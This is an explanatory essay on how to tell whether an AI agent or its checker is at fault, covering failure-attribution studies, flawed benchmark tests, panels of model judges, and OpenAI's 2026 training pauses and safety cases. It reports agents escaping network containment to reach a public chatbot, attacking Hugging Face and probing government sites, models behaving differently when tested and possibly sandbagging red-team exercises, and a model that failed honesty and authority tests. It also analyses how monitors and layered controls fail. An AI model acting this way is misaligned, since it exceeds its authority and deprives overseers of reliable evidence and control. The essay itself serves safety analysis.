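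The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in service. The four-legged robot's controller would count as learned, because its networks stay fixed while its behaviour adapts to the ground. If a Neural Simplex controller retrains itself after an alarm, it would count as learning, and its developers would have to show that it remains safe after every change.

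## Language-model agents and the systems that check them

A checker that rejects an agent's work may itself be wrong, just as a runtime monitor may be wrong about a learned controller. Suppose a company asks a language-model agent to add up last month's sales. The agent answers $40,200, and an automatic checker rejects the answer because the expected total was $41,000. The agent may have skipped an invoice, or the checker may be using an old price list. The task may be ambiguous, because "last month" could mean September or the past 30 days. The database tool may also have returned only the first 1,000 rows without an error message.

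To narrow this ambiguity group, the company needs evidence that depends on only some of the group's members. Running the query by hand tests the tool, and asking the person who set the task settles what "last month" meant. Adding up the invoices then shows whether the agent or the checker was wrong. These checks are easy for one sum, but much harder when several agents have taken a hundred steps between them and the checker is another language model.

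The comparison with sensors is imperfect because an agent can respond to being checked. A vane freezes whether or not a computer is comparing it with another vane, but a language model may recognise a test and behave differently during it. OpenAI's training guidelines, published in September 2026, call for tracking this behaviour, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an account in the Chinese financial press.

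A passed test is weaker evidence when agents can recognise the test. Suppose one agent in ten would misbehave in service, and a test catches 90 percent of those agents. An agent that passes then has about a 1 percent chance of being bad. If half of the bad agents recognise the test and behave well during it, the chance rises to nearly 6 percent.

An agent may also be able to change the evidence. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines recommend tamper-proof records of what agents do, for instance in storage where each entry can be written only once. If a checker's verdicts determine the reward, training also reinforces behaviour that the checker accepts by mistake.

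### Which agent made the mistake

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could diagnose a failed team of agents. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures by 127 teams trying to answer real-world questions. An algorithm assembled all the teams except Magentic-One, which people designed. Its five agents do jobs such as browsing the web and reading files.

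Zhang and colleagues define a *decisive error* as a step that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. If a log contains several, they blame the earliest, so each log has a single right answer even when a full diagnosis would list several errors.

Three experts labelled the failures by reading the logs, which took them 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure. They marked between 15 and 30 percent of their own labels as uncertain. They discussed those cases until everyone was persuaded, rather than taking the majority view.

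The language model, GPT-4o, then tried to match the labels in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time and stopping at the first mistake, and repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained the error. The table averages the results over both kinds of team, with and without the correct answer to the original question.

| Method | Named the right agent | Named the right step |
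|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |

No method had the best score on both measures. Reading the whole log helped the model compare the agents, but it then had trouble finding a particular step in a long text. Even the best method for finding the step was only slightly better than chance. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods scored close to zero.

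Combining methods helped a little. On Magentic-One's failures, the model first named an agent from the whole log and then went through only that agent's steps. This raised its accuracy at naming the step from 7.9 to 12.3 percent, but used almost nine times as much text as reading the log once. Two models trained to reason at length, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, did not consistently outperform GPT-4o.

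These diagnoses are more useful when aggregated over many failures. In Magentic-One, all three methods identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent source of failure, matching the experts' labels. A developer could use that result to decide which agent to improve, but a system that used the individual diagnoses to remove an agent mid-task would remove the wrong one nearly half the time.

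By October 2026 newer methods had improved on these. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents EMFA, which tracks how an error spreads from one step to later ones. EMFA identified the right step more often than any method it was compared with, on both parts of Who&When. It stayed relatively accurate on longer logs, but gave up some accuracy in identifying the right agent. Every method in the comparison was still markedly worse at identifying steps than agents.

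Part of that gap comes from how researchers score the answers. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that one agent may act many times in a log, so a method can choose the wrong step and still get the agent right. All the steps of one agent form a single ambiguity group. Identifying that group is enough to replace the agent but not to repair its work.

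Researchers have also looked for better labels than an expert's reading of a log. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a set of 12,326 failures whose causes are known in advance. The researchers took successful runs, inserted an error at a chosen step, and kept only the runs that then failed. As with other fault injection, the inserted errors may not resemble natural ones.

Chance can also mislead, because the same agents may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. If a team already fails one time in five from a given point, a harmless change there will sometimes seem to cause a failure. Repeating each run several times would expose most of these cases.

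Some newer work no longer assumes that each failure has a single cause. *DeFA* (2026) tests its method on 300 cases from Who&When Pro, some of which have more than one acceptable answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise combines several perspectives on each failure, and requires the reason and a better action as well as the step. This approach is closer to consistency-based diagnosis, which keeps every explanation that fits the evidence.

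### Tests that rejected correct programs

A checker's errors are easier to measure when the checker is a fixed set of tests. Developers used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems drawn from real repairs to 12 open-source projects, to compare coding models. For each problem, a model receives a description of the fault and the code from before the repair. It solves the problem if its new code passes tests it has not seen.

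OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because the company's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. The company found that at least 82 of them (59.4 percent) had flawed tests that reject working solutions.

The auditors separated test errors from model errors by comparing each test with the problem's description. If a test required something the description did not specify, a correct program could fail it. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team checked every flaw they reported.

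In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required one particular implementation. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description, so solutions that gave the function another name failed. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features the description didn't mention. One of these problems came from a repair that fixed three faults, and the tests covered all three although the description mentioned only one. Another 5.1 percent of the problems had other flaws.

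Such a flaw lies in the mismatch between the description and the test, so which of them to call faulty is partly a matter of taste. Adding the function's name to the description would fix the first example just as well as rewriting the test. OpenAI attributes all 82 cases to the tests in its summary, but to "test design and/or problem description" in its detailed account. The difference matters to someone choosing a repair, but either fault makes the score unreliable.

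The audit also does not show that o3's programs were correct on those 82 problems. A model can make a real mistake on a problem whose test would also have rejected a correct answer. The auditors found faults in the checker, which does not establish why each attempt failed.

The 59.4 percent rate applies only to problems that o3 often failed, and the rate among the other 362 is probably much lower. Even so, the 82 faulty problems make up 16.4 percent of the full set. A model that solved every other problem would score 83.6 percent, and the best published score was already 80.9 percent. Most of the remaining room for improvement was therefore on problems that the tests made extremely difficult or impossible to solve fairly.

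Some models passed tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, including GPT-5.2, which passed 31. On one, its written reasoning mentioned details from the software's release notes and a parameter that the tests required but the description did not. OpenAI also found that every leading model it examined could reproduce some of the original repairs or descriptions word for word. A pass could therefore mean that the model had seen the answer in training.

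All 500 problems had been through a review in 2024, in which three experts examined each of 1,699 candidates to remove exactly these flaws. The review missed at least 82, which became conspicuous only when models could solve most of the sound problems. When almost every agent failed, faulty tests added little to the total number of failures, but as agents improve, these tests cause a larger share of them.

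OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it too. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. The audit used a largely automated process to search the models' attempts and the records of their failures for signs of a flawed test.

### When a panel of judges splits

Many tasks have no tests to run, so developers use language models as judges, sometimes several at once. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* used GPT-5.1 to grade other models' explanations of failures from 1 to 10, then repeated the grading with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The three judges ranked those models in nearly the same order.

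This result makes it unlikely that the ranking depends on which of the three judges did the grading. It is weaker evidence that the ranking is right, because language models often share errors. Judges can also agree on an overall ranking while disagreeing about many individual cases, because those disagreements partly cancel out when averaged.

When judges split on a case, the case is probably difficult. Suppose three judges give yes-or-no verdicts on 1,000 pieces of work. Each judge is wrong 2 percent of the time on the 900 easy ones and 40 percent of the time on the 100 hard ones. Within each group, their errors are independent.

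| Verdict | Pieces of work | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 875 | 6 |
| Split 2–1 | 125 | 30 |

The majority is wrong in about one in four split verdicts, but fewer than one in 100 unanimous verdicts are wrong. Following the majority in every case gives 36 errors, compared with 58 for a single judge. If people review the 125 splits and decide them correctly, six errors remain. The panel is therefore much better at flagging cases for review than at deciding them. The same was true of the programs written by coding agents.

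That advantage disappears if the judges share a stronger bias. If each were wrong on 90 percent of the hard cases, the panel would be unanimously wrong on about 73 of the 100, and nobody would review those cases because the judges agreed.

A panel also cannot settle a dispute about what the task meant. In the sales example, two judges might take "last month" to mean September while the third counts back 30 days, and all three may have done the sums correctly. Adding more judges would show which reading is more common among language models, but only the person who set the task knows which one was intended.

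Both groups of human experts described above looked at the evidence again when a case was in doubt. Zhang and colleagues' annotators discussed their uncertain labels, and OpenAI's second team re-examined the flaws the engineers had reported. Discussion among judges helps if one of them points to a line in the log that the others missed. If nobody points out anything new, discussion can make a split verdict unanimous without making it more reliable.

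### Pausing before the cause is known

Developers increasingly stop an agent before they look for the cause of a failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after failures that its existing tests had missed. Before restoring limited access, it added a monitor that follows the whole course of a task. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who has to decide whether the agent or the monitor is wrong and lets the model continue if the alarm was false.

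Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a time limit that OpenAI set for its research staff in August 2026. If an alert suggests a serious security violation, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity, even without proof that the agent was at fault. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

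A month later, an incident tested these arrangements. On 20 September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past the company's internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes the company's report at length.

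When OpenAI announced the pause, it had found the gap in its network controls and knew what the agent had sent. It had also added two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented the access. But it had not yet confirmed that the gap was closed or finished *red-teaming* the system (deliberately attacking it to find other weaknesses).

The gap explains how the agent reached the chatbot but not why it tried to. OpenAI said that the reward signal in that run already penalised such behaviour correctly, which counts against the most obvious explanation, that the reward encouraged it. The company decided not to resume training that model.

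The automatic stop also failed. A reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run continued, and staff were unsure whether it should have stopped by itself. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later, which was five times the limit if the August rule covered this alert.

Pausing training was safe whichever explanation was right, so it met the rule for acting under ambiguity. A pause loses the company money and time but does not endanger anyone, unlike a flight computer that switches off in the air. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that other agents had acted beyond their instructions on government websites during the summer.

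OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after the model did worse than its predecessor in tests of honesty and of staying within its authority. The company hopes to keep the same base model and put it through further reinforcement learning, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. This is much like a mechanic replacing a whole unit without knowing which part inside it failed. The approach works only if the fault is not in the base model.

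### A safety case for each training run

On 28 September OpenAI proposed making such decisions before a training run as well as after an alarm. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning of their most advanced models. Ideally, they would produce a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

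The proposed documents cover how the developer discourages bad behaviour in training, contains the model, and monitors what it does. In 卜's account, another staff member writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. The developer also needs a plan for pausing every affected run if a new discovery undermines the argument.

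These rules do not depend on a diagnosis, but the guidelines call for one after a serious incident. Researchers would look for the cause with *ablation*, removing a suspected ingredient to see whether the behaviour goes away, or with *resampling*, running the model again from the same point to see how often the behaviour recurs. Both are active tests that can be slow and costly, which is one reason to pause while they run.

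OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company.

### Do layers of checks need a diagnosis?

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defends layered protection on the grounds that if one layer fails, others can prevent the harm, limit it, or alert staff in time to intervene. It adds that the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents showed why nobody should rely on containment alone. On this view, a developer does not need to know whether the model, the reward or the network was at fault, as long as some layer stops the agent.

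The incident of 20 September gives this view some support. Containment and the automatic stop both failed, but an alert went out and a person ended the run.

The same incident is also the best evidence for the opposing view, that layers give false assurance if nobody can locate their errors. OpenAI already had a safety case, which assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false when the company relied on it. Kahn (2026) points out in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security improvements made after the Hugging Face attack were not enough.

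One incident in which two layers failed together cannot show how often this happens, but it is a good reason to ask for evidence that the layers fail independently before multiplying their failure rates.

One layer can also hide another's deterioration, as masking did on the Malaysia Airlines 777. Suppose agents try to cross a boundary 100 times a month. Containment stops 99 of the attempts, and a monitor catches nine-tenths of the rest, so about one attempt succeeds every ten months. If containment deteriorates and stops only 90, about one attempt succeeds every month. A developer who counts only successful crossings may not notice the change until the harm is done, but counting the monitor's catches would show a rise from about one a month to nine.

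Counting what each layer stops can therefore show which layer is weakening, even if nobody diagnoses the individual attempts. This answers much of the objection for behaviour the monitor can detect, but it does not help with behaviour that every layer misses, because that behaviour appears in none of the counts.

Red-teaming is meant to find those cases. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet, break through security boundaries, or contact agents from which they should be isolated. The developer can locate and close each gap they find before a training run depends on the affected safeguard. If the models try less hard in these exercises than they might elsewhere, some gaps will stay open, and the results will look the same as if there were none.
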